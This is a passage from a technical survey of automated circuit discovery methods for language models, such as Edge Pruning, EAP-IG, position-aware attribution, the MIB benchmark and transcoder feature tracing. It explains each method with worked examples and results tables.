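Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", either after an instruction or after three worked examples. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 high-end graphics processors.

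| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Circuits with less than 0.04% of the full model's edges came close to its accuracy but reproduced its individual answers less well. On the prompts used to find them, each circuit gave a different answer from the full model about 9–10% of the time, including cases where the circuit was right and the model was wrong.

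The two CodeLlama circuits share far more edges than they would by chance, and Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The shared edges make up 35% of the edges that appear in at least one of the circuits. When the team repeated searches for the same task on GPT-2 small from different random starting points, this figure was usually 50–70%. The models and tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the difference between the CodeLlama circuits may come from the search itself.

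A circuit of 1,000 edges is also hard to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region, in which one head attends from the operator ("and" or "or") to the item before it, and a later head attends to the operator from the item after it. They suspect that these two heads evaluate the expression, but they didn't test this.

### Masks on blocks, heads and neurons

An edge between two MLP layers doesn't show which of the thousands of neurons in each layer matter. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) put masks on nodes instead of edges. They mask whole attention and MLP layers, heads, and the neurons inside them at the same time. As in Edge Pruning, each mask mixes a clean value with a corrupted one. Removing a layer also removes everything inside it.

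The training objective is

(1 − λ) × (KL divergence + task loss) + λ × expected number of masks kept

where a higher λ gives a smaller circuit. The task loss is positive when the right answer doesn't lead the wrong one by a set margin. It therefore rewards correct answers even where the full model is wrong, the same problem that arises when compression methods select neurons by their fit to the correct labels.

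For name completion in GPT-2 small, node pruning removed 76% of the heads, half the MLP layers and most of the MLP neurons. Edge Pruning removed 43% of the heads and no MLP layers, though a layer counts as kept if even a few of its edges remain. Both circuits were about 95% accurate, but Edge Pruning's was closer to the full model's output distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47. On Greater-Than, node pruning kept only nine heads, and the two methods' divergences were almost equal (0.05 and 0.04).

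The name-completion circuit has no attention heads in layers 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11. It therefore lacks at least eight of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, including both previous token heads and two of the four S-inhibition heads. The corrupted prompts might explain some of this. If they repeat a name in the same place as the clean prompts, heads that only carry the position of the repetition have the same output on both, and the search can remove them without changing the circuit's output. The circuit may also do the task slightly differently.

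Masking nodes saves a lot of memory because there are far fewer nodes than edges. Haider and colleagues report that it used 6 GB for GPT-2 small, compared with 33 GB for Edge Pruning, and took 350 seconds. They also ran the search on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40 GB processor. On name completion, the search removed 91% of the heads but only 28% of the MLP layers. The main drawback is that the circuit doesn't show which of the remaining nodes are connected. Pruning the edges between them afterwards partly fixes this, and it raised the share of edges removed on GPT-2 small from 93.4% to 97.1%.

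### Noise in place of corrupted prompts

All these searches need someone to design corrupted prompts. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, avoid this by adding noise. For a component with output h, the rest of the network receives

λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the component's outputs over a batch of prompts. The search learns a separate λ for each component. A value near 1 lets the signal through, and a value near 0 replaces it with noise.

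The objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is needed to predict something else. The circuit should carry as much information as possible about the model's output and as little as possible about the rest of the network's activity. Neither quantity can be computed exactly, so the method minimises the KL divergence between the noisy and original outputs, plus a penalty for letting signals through. It then keeps the components with the highest λ.

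On name completion, this method gave a higher logit difference than ACDC in circuits with few heads. On Greater-Than, ACDC did better in circuits of fewer than about 70 nodes, and Bian and colleagues suggest this is because the task has many correct answers. When they selected edges instead, their method beat ACDC and edge attribution patching on both tasks. On GPT-2 XL, which has 2.2 million edges, their method gave a higher logit difference than edge attribution patching when 30,000 to 70,000 edges were left.

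The search doesn't need corrupted prompts, but Bian and colleagues used them to test the finished circuits. The choice of prompts still matters, as it does for mean ablation, because the average of the noise still includes anything that stays the same across the batch.

### An agent that learns to remove edges

ACDC and the mask methods start from scratch for every behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's choices to earn more reward, to train one agent to remove edges for many behaviours. A gradient method first reduces GPT-2 small's graph to the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop, but it can't restore an edge it has removed.

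The agent's reward at each step depends on faithfulness f, calculated here from KL divergence. It is the change in

w × (share of the 3,000 edges removed) − λ × max(0, target − f)

With a large λ, the agent gains by removing edges until f falls below the target and then loses heavily.

Khadka trained the agent on twelve tasks: four variants each of name completion, Greater-Than and Python documentation. He then froze it and tested it on seven new behaviours. Its circuits had a faithfulness of 0.997 for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, but 0.83 for a simple syllogism. After 80 more rounds of training on the syllogism alone, faithfulness rose to 0.92 and the circuit shrank from 1,175 edges to 290. Agents trained from scratch on the new behaviours, for more than twice as long, ended with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger. This is good evidence that some skill at removing edges transfers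 to new behaviours.

The agent still doesn't beat ACDC on circuit size. These are the circuits with faithfulness of about 0.9 or more, where a run is one forward pass through the model:

| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC runs | Agent edges | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 211 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 19,940 | 725 | 2,448 |
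| "He" or "she" (new) | 67 | 4,155 | 390 | 2,422 |
| Simple syllogism (new) | 108 | 7,682 | 290 | 2,446 |

ACDC found the smaller circuit for nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison. It never reached 0.9 on the tenth, naming a country's capital. The agent's totals leave out about 600,000 runs of initial training and 40,000 runs of extra training for each new behaviour. With those runs included, the agent has saved no computation so far.

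The first filter also limits what the agent can find. Khadka left out the task of continuing repeated sequences because a faithful circuit needed about 16,000 candidate edges, too many for the agent. But within the 3,000 edges, the agent did more than copy the gradient scores, and for nine of ten behaviours its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-scoring edges.

### What joint optimisation gains

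The order of deletion can change which circuit ACDC finds. Suppose edge A alone is enough for a behaviour, and so are B and C together. If ACDC tests A first, it deletes A because B and C still work, and then has to keep both. A search that adjusts all three masks together can find the smaller circuit, A alone. It can also raise an edge's mask again if the edge becomes important after others are removed. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best circuit, but Edge Pruning's results on the harder name-completion task suggest that these advantages matter in practice.

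Joint optimisation doesn't solve the OR case. A circuit with only one branch is just as faithful as a circuit with both and has fewer edges, so it scores better on the objective. The random starting point may then determine which branch remains.

### Subnetworks that do the task another way

Learning a mask may produce a subnetwork that does the task by accident, which can happen even in untrained networks. In the shuffled-weights test of Conmy and colleagues, an earlier mask-learning method, Subnetwork Probing, could still bring the shuffled model's output somewhat closer to the original model's, especially when it replaced removed parts with zeros. Haider and colleagues prefer to replace removed parts with corrupted values rather than zeros or averages because a search may otherwise learn a new solution instead of finding the one the model uses.

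In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that a learned circuit need not be unique. They learned one mask for name completion in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and still found good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

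When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. The second circuit therefore doesn't perform the task independently in the otherwise intact model. It may depend on the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit, or work only when the rest of the network is inactive. The results don't fully establish their conclusion that the model normally contains many separate mechanisms for the same task.

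Accuracy is also a weak test of whether a circuit works like the model. In Haider and colleagues' comparison, a DiscoGP circuit chose the right name 93% of the time, but its KL divergence from the full model was 6.7, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. The two-circuit search extends DiscoGP, which learns a mask and sets removed edges to zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues found low-overlap circuits with other search methods too, so setting edges to zero can't fully explain the low overlap.

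The circuit with the better KL score can be the wrong one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from ACDC, two gradient methods and a mask-learning method. In 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. The two measures can differ for harmless reasons, since a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer. But when they restored some of the full model's signals in 100 cases where the disagreement persisted, the ranking reversed in 96. This suggests that some circuits score well because they suit the artificial inputs that ablation creates.

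More varied prompts can help. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the model on one prompt while computing a very different function overall. Researchers can also check individual edges in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues removed each edge of four learned circuits, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges mattered only to the circuit, possibly because the search had left out the backups that make those edges dispensable in the full model.

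## Scoring every connection once, then growing a connected circuit

ACDC needs thousands of runs of the model, and Edge Pruning has to train a mask for every edge. Another approach uses less compute. It scores all the edges in one analysis of the full network, then uses those scores to grow a circuit backward from the output. This keeps the circuit attached to the output, but the scores describe the full network and aren't updated as the circuit grows.

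### Estimating an edge's effect from a gradient

Testing one edge by patching takes a forward pass, so testing every edge in GPT-2 small takes 32,491 passes for each pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

Consider an edge from component u to component v. Let z be u's output on the clean input and z′ its output on the corrupted input. Since v takes in a sum of earlier outputs, corrupting this edge alone changes v's input by z′ − z. For a small change, the effect on the loss L is roughly the change multiplied by the slope:

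change in L ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. The loss is the negative of the task's measure, such as the logit difference, so a positive score means corrupting the edge hurts performance. The outputs are vectors, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If z = (3, 1), z′ = (1, 1) and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2), the score is (−2)(−0.5) + (0)(0.2) = 1, so corrupting the edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.

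The method is fast because all edges leaving u share the same z′ − z, and all edges entering v share the same gradient. The two forward passes give all the differences and the backward pass gives all the gradients, so each edge then needs only a multiplication.

### Why a flat gradient hides an important edge

EAP assumes the slope at the clean input holds all the way to the corrupted value. Suppose the logit difference rises from 0 to 1 as an edge's activation rises from 0 to 1, then levels off. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference by 1. But the curve is flat at 2, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

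Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, which uses a technique called integrated gradients. It runs the model on several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs and averages the gradients:

score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) × sum over k = 1 to m of ∂L(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)) / ∂(input of v)

Here s and s′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs, and m is the number of steps. If m = 5 and the edge's activation rises evenly with the blend, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes of the logit difference at these values are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying this average by the activation difference of 2 gives a score of 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

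Blending can also help with the OR case. Suppose A and B each output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and their sum feeds the same levelling-off curve. EAP gives both edges a score of 0. EAP-IG gives each edge 0.4, because both outputs shrink together as the input moves toward the corrupted one. This works only if the corrupted input switches off both components.

EAP-IG takes m times as much computation as EAP. Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three gave similar results. Averaging the gradients at just the clean and corrupted inputs worked about as well on five of their six tasks, so most of the benefit comes from including gradients at inputs other than the clean one. Blending also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the loss. On the clean input, the model's divergence from itself is zero and so is its gradient, so EAP would score every edge at zero.

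### Growing the circuit backward from the output

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the n highest-scoring edges, but these may not connect. Hanna and colleagues instead used a greedy search:

1. Start with only the output node.
2. List every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the highest absolute score, along with the node it comes from.
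4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n edges.
5. Delete any node left without an incoming or outgoing edge, and repeat until none remain.

Using absolute scores lets in edges that push against the right answer, such as those from the negative name movers. The difference from simple ranking is visible in a graph with five nodes (the input, P, Q, R and the output) and six edges:

| Edge | Absolute score |
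|---|---|
| Input → P | 0.9 |
| P → Q | 0.8 |
| R → output | 0.7 |
| Input → R | 0.5 |
| Input → output | 0.4 |
| Q → output | 0.3 |

The three highest-scoring edges are input → P, P → Q and R → output. P and Q have no route to the output, and R receives nothing from the input, so cleanup deletes all three edges. Greedy growth starts at the output and adds R → output, then input → R, then input → output, all of which lie on complete paths.

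Growing a circuit from the output can still leave a node without an input. In the example, the fourth edge added is Q → output, but Q has no input until the fifth step adds P → Q. If the search stops at four edges, cleanup removes Q. Greedy growth can also miss a strong chain because its last edge is weak. Here, input → P → Q → output has a total score of 2.0, but greedy growth picks three edges with a total of 1.6. Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best connected circuit exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for large graphs.

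### Scores from a network that the circuit no longer resembles

Adding an edge to the circuit changes what the other edges can contribute, but the search doesn't recalculate their scores. EAP's estimate for an edge assumes that every other edge carries its clean value. In a finished circuit with 2% of the edges, the other 98% carry corrupted values. An edge that mattered in the full network may do nothing in the circuit because the components it works with are missing.

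Fixed scores have an advantage in the AND case, where a growing search that tests each addition finds nothing. EAP gives both A and B a high score because each matters while the other is present, so greedy growth adds both. But a search using fixed scores can't detect when an edge has become redundant or when an omitted edge has become essential.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide some evidence that scoring edges only once makes circuits less accurate. On their token-copying task, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges kept 79–99%. ACDC tests each edge in the current circuit, but it also uses real patching instead of gradients, and this comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

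### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks. They also built circuits from exact patching scores, which measure each edge's effect directly. Like the gradient scores, these stay fixed as the circuit grows. They aimed for 85% faithfulness with 1–2% of the 32,491 edges, or about 325–650 edges.

| Task | Example | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | "John gave a bottle of milk to": Mary | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6, while exact scores quickly pass 0.8 |
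| Gender bias | "The nurse said that": she | Both pass 0.8 but trail exact scores in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | "from the year 1741 to the year 17": above 41 | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capitals | "Tirana, the capital of": Albania | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": are | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges |
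| Categories | "diamonds, and other": gems | EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 1 by 2,000 edges, when EAP is about halfway |

EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on every task. Every task had a circuit that reached 85%, and the smallest of these came from exact scores or from EAP-IG with KL divergence. The circuit for categories was much larger than the others. It also outperformed the circuits from exact scores, but it may have left out heads that work against the right answer, so Hanna and colleagues treat this result with caution.

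On verb agreement, the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer is essential, but EAP scored it too low. Cleanup then removed the entire circuit at 100 and 200 edges. EAP-IG avoided this, although its scores weren't consistently closer to the exact ones. It was mainly better at ranking the few most important edges.

A circuit that looks right can also fail because it is missing a single edge. For name completion, the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached only 51%. Earlier researchers had taken high overlap with known circuits as evidence that EAP worked.

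Overlap is similarly unreliable for comparing tasks. The circuits for capitals and categories overlapped by 58%, measured as the share of nodes in either circuit that were in both. The categories circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Overlap can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), mainly because very low overlap does predict failure.

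### Separate scores for each position

Most methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions before ranking it. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify two problems with this. An edge that scores 10 at one position and −9 at another totals only 1, although it matters at both. And an edge that scores 1 at each of 12 positions outranks an edge that scores 10 at a single position.

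These problems are common enough to affect the results. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges for name completion in GPT-2 small twice, once with cancellation between positions and once without. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists made with the same method from different subsets of the data.

PEAP scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections through which attention heads move information between positions. For each of these connections, it calculates how the head's output would change if a single query, key or value were replaced with its corrupted version, then multiplies that change by the gradient at the head's output. An adapted version of the greedy search then builds the circuit.

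Prompts of different lengths have no obvious matching positions, so Haklay and colleagues divide them into labelled spans, such as the subject and the starting year. A language model can choose and apply the labels, and it did better when also given a mask marking the tokens that most affected the studied model's answer. With the mask, the circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-designed labels. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, and the researchers discarded up to 10% of the examples because the labelling was invalid.

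On Greater-Than, PEAP's circuits were as faithful as ordinary circuits but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this gain comes from how the method counts edges, since an ordinary circuit has to include each edge at every position. Separating edges by position is still useful, because it shows where in the prompt each component matters.

Position-aware scores still depend on how one estimates an edge's effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies PEAP to models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, then repeats the search with a different attribution method. On average, only 42% of the edges in either top-200 list were in both. This is far above the chance level of at most about 6%, but the circuits clearly differ.

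### Adding complete paths

*MINAR* avoids such loose ends by adding complete paths. It picks the highest-scoring edge that isn't yet in the circuit, adds whichever path through that edge has the largest total score, and repeats this for K edges in all. Finding such a path is fast because a computational graph has no loops. In the five-node example, the search starts with input → P and adds input → P → Q → output, the strong chain that greedy growth left out.

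The disadvantage is that a path can bring in weak edges just because they complete it. Since the scores are absolute values, adding them up also favours longer paths.

The method is for graph neural networks, which work on data such as road maps, where points have connections of different lengths. One test network had learned to calculate shortest distances from a starting point. The standard algorithm for this, Bellman-Ford, repeatedly updates each point's distance to

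the minimum over neighbours of (neighbour's distance + length of the connection)

Earlier theory had predicted that a network could do this with only 10 parameters. *MINAR* recovered exactly that circuit from a computational graph with 18,240 edges, using EAP or EAP-IG scores. This is a better test than comparing against a circuit found by hand, because the correct answer is known. But it was an easy case, because training had pushed unnecessary weights toward zero, and ranking edges by weight size found the same circuit.

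In a second network trained to do two tasks, the circuit showed a shortcut. The network used the shortest distances to determine which points are reachable, when it should have done a separate search.

### Comparing methods on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares circuit methods on the same models and tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its circuit track, which covers name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Researchers submit either edge scores or circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and the benchmark tests them on hidden prompts.

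Let f(k) be the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges. The two measures are

CPR = area under f(k), from k = 0 to 1

CMD = area under |1 − f(k)|, from k = 0 to 1

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) rewards components that improve the task score, so higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) measures distance from the full model, so 0 is best. If faithfulness is 0.5 over a quarter of the size range, 1.5 over another quarter and 1 over the rest, CPR is 1, the same as if every circuit matched the model, but CMD is 0.25.

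These are some of the 2025 results for name completion:

| Method | GPT-2 small: CPR | GPT-2 small: CMD | Qwen 2.5: CPR | Qwen 2.5: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Average of four scoring methods | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG with improved selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

The CPR and CMD columns for a model can't describe the same circuits, because a set of circuits with a CPR of 1.85 would have a CMD of at least 0.85. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, explain that the benchmark ranks edges by absolute score for CMD but by signed score for CPR, which leaves out negative components. A method can therefore do well on both measures without producing a single circuit that does well on both.

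Nikankin and colleagues developed the improved selection in the last row, which replaces greedy growth with integer linear programming. This finds the highest total score possible for a given number of edges while requiring every node to have a connection on both sides. In the five-node example, it would choose the chain with a total of 2.0 instead of the greedy circuit with 1.6. In their experiments, it reached much higher totals than greedy growth, but faithfulness hardly improved. This suggests that the scores limit the method more than the search does. Adding up the scores treats each edge's effect as independent of the others, which even a perfect search can't correct.

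The scores also vary with the choice of prompts. In GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges scored positive on some samples of the name-completion data and negative on others. Filtering out these unstable edges improved CPR for Qwen 2.5 from 2.26 to 2.62 on validation data, but worsened CMD from 0.03 to 0.28.

By September 2026, the leading entry was Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a ranking from sets of components instead of scoring each one separately. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. This means that, on average, the method's circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of the method's lead in CPR comes from this overshoot.

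Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for rewarding overshoot and for giving too much weight to large circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges. Even a random ordering gets about 0.25, roughly what EAP scored on Qwen 2.5, because the last circuit contains the whole network.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying negative components, since including them lowers faithfulness. CMD is still the better measure if the aim is to explain what the model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, which modifies how gradients pass through the network, ranked first by CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and second on the other two.

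Another way to deal with overshoot is to count any faithfulness above 1 as 1. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) did this in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, which studies how irrelevant numbers in a prompt shift the answers of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. EAP-IG had a CPR between 0.92 and 0.97 and beat EAP in seven of eight comparisons. Methods that scored whole components instead of edges reached at most 0.71.

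Researchers still grow circuits backward from the output, although this isn't always the best choice. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tries both greedy growth and simple ranking for each scoring method and keeps whichever works better on validation data.

### Circuit size depends on the faithfulness target

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of GPT-2 small to find out whether adversarial training leads to smaller circuits. One version received ordinary further training. The other also trained on token embeddings that an attack had altered slightly to cause errors, which made it more robust. Both chose the right name more than 99% of the time. Elimadi scored the edges with EAP-IG and recorded the smallest tested circuit that reached each level of faithfulness:

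| Faithfulness target | Ordinary model: edges | Robust model: edges |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70%, the two tie at 85%, and the robust model's circuit is a quarter the size of the ordinary model's at 90%. The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in other robust models and with different training text, so it's unlikely to be due to chance in one training run.

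The gap at 90% still looks larger than the underlying difference. At 1,000 edges, faithfulness was 0.87 for the ordinary model's circuit and 0.91 for the robust model's. The ordinary model's faithfulness then rises very slowly, to 0.89 at 2,000 edges and 0.90 at 4,000, so making up a small shortfall takes thousands of extra edges. Elimadi also tested only certain sizes, roughly doubling each time, so two models can tie even if one needs fewer edges.

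These counts come from keeping the highest-scoring edges without requiring them to connect. When Elimadi rebuilt the circuits with greedy growth, their overall faithfulness improved, so the number of edges needed to reach a target probably also depends on the construction method.

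## Tracing which earlier features switched on a later one

Edge scores can show that one MLP layer affects another, but not what information passes between them. Identifying that information requires smaller components with recognisable meanings. Researchers used neurons for this in image networks, but a neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

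Many researchers therefore train a second network that splits the model's activations into learned features, each active on few inputs. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) start from one learned feature and repeatedly add the earlier features that contributed most to it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) usually calculate the contributions between all active features, then prune the result. Neither method ablates anything, so researchers have to check the circuits with separate tests.

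### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a list of activations x from one place in a model, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations z, and rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

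|x − rebuilt x|² + λ × sum of the feature activations

The second term keeps most features at zero. In a hypothetical example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE splits the activations at the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports. In their experiments, the list of features was 32 times as long as x, which gives 24,576 features for one layer of GPT-2 small.

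SAE features describe what a model represents at one point, but not how an MLP layer turns one set of features into the next. Each feature is a mix of many neurons, so connecting a feature before the MLP to one after it means tracing through all of them. A gradient can estimate the connection for one input, but the estimate changes with the input. For example, it might show that a feature for Polish surnames activated a later feature in one sentence, but not whether English surnames would do the same.

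A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP with a wider layer that has few active features. Dunefsky and colleagues read the texts that most activated 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features in Pythia-410M, a small language model, without knowing which type each feature was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. For the same number of active features, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

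### The contribution of one feature to another

A transcoder's output is a sum of decoder vectors, and the residual stream adds up the outputs of all layers. A later feature multiplies this stream by its encoder vector. The contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is therefore

contribution = z_i × (d_i · e_j)

where z_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its decoder vector and e_j is the encoder vector of feature j. Suppose d_i = (2, −1, 0) and e_j = (0.5, 0.2, 3). Their dot product is 1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. If feature i has an activation of 5, it contributes 4 to feature j. On another input, where its activation is 2, it contributes 1.6.

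The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so the 0.8 holds for every input. Only the activation changes. (The model also rescales the stream before each layer by a factor that varies with the input, and the method multiplies the contributions by that factor.)

The same idea can be used to find which tokens directly activate a feature. Multiplying the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary gives a list of scores that Dunefsky and colleagues call a de-embedding. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

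A large dot product doesn't show that the model ever uses the connection. Ameisen and colleagues found large dot products between features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. They got more interpretable connections by also accounting for how strongly the two features activate together. However, the result then depends on the text again, and this method handles inhibition poorly.

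Information can also arrive from earlier tokens through attention heads. Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention weights at their values for the current input, so a head simply applies a fixed transformation to each earlier token's stream. The contribution of token s through a head is

attention weight × (e_j · transformed stream at s)

This can again be split into the contributions of the features that wrote to that stream.

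### The greedy path search

The search starts with a feature that is active on some prompt:

1. Begin with a path that contains only this feature.
2. Calculate the contribution to the end of the path from every feature in an earlier layer at the same token, from every earlier attention head at each token it can attend to, and from the token embedding.
3. Extend the path with each of the N largest contributors, which gives N longer paths.
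4. If there are several paths, do this for each one, then keep the N extended paths with the largest contributions overall.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the new ends for a chosen number of rounds.
6. Merge all the paths into one graph, adding up a node's contributions from different paths and counting any stretch that paths share only once.

At each step back, the method measures an earlier feature's contribution by its effect on the starting feature. In the numerical example, feature i contributes 4 to the starting feature j through a connection of 0.8. If an even earlier feature h contributed 3 to feature i, the path from h through i contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to j.

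The search ranks contributions by their signed values, so features that inhibit the target rarely enter the graph. It can also drop a feature that contributes through many small paths, because it ranks each path separately.

This search treats AND and OR differently from a search that adds or removes components. Suppose features A and B each contribute 1 to a later feature when on. If the later feature's constant term is −1.5, it activates only when both are on (AND), whereas if the constant is −0.5, either one is enough (OR). On a prompt where both are on, each contributes 1 whether the case is AND or OR, so the search can include both. But the two cases can't be distinguished by the contributions alone, and a backup that is inactive on the prompt contributes nothing.

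### Guessing a feature's meaning from its circuit

If these circuits are informative, a researcher should be able to work out what activates a feature without seeing any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this with nine random features from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small. They could look at activations, circuits and de-embeddings, but not the prompts. In most cases they also couldn't look at which first-layer features were active, because those features often reveal the exact words.

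| Guess from the circuit | What activated the feature | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| The word "All" | The same | Success |
| "Said" or "told" in an interview | The same | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| Mostly unclear, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
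| Not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any kind of text | Mostly a success |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A wider range of local contexts | Failure |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

In the citation case, the circuit led back to features for semicolons at the current token, years one token earlier, surnames two tokens earlier and an opening bracket six tokens earlier. The prompt turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

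At least five good guesses out of nine is impressive, since thousands of meanings are possible. But nine is a small sample, and Dunefsky and colleagues rated their own guesses. Their ratings are also debatable, because the guess about biology was arguably more informative than correctly identifying a feature as mostly unclear.

In GPT-2 small, the "caught" feature's activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations became 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders lost much of this difference, so a circuit built from them can't fully explain how the model distinguishes the two uses.

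### Greater-Than in terms of features

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied the Greater-Than task with 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", one for each two-digit ending of the first year. They traced the output back to features in MLP 10, and from there through attention head 9.1 to first-layer features for two-digit numbers. Earlier work on the circuit had also identified MLP 10 and head 9.1.

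Each of the most important MLP 10 features responds to starting years in a certain range and raises the logits of later years. The fixed connections, calculated without any prompt, also led back to two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.
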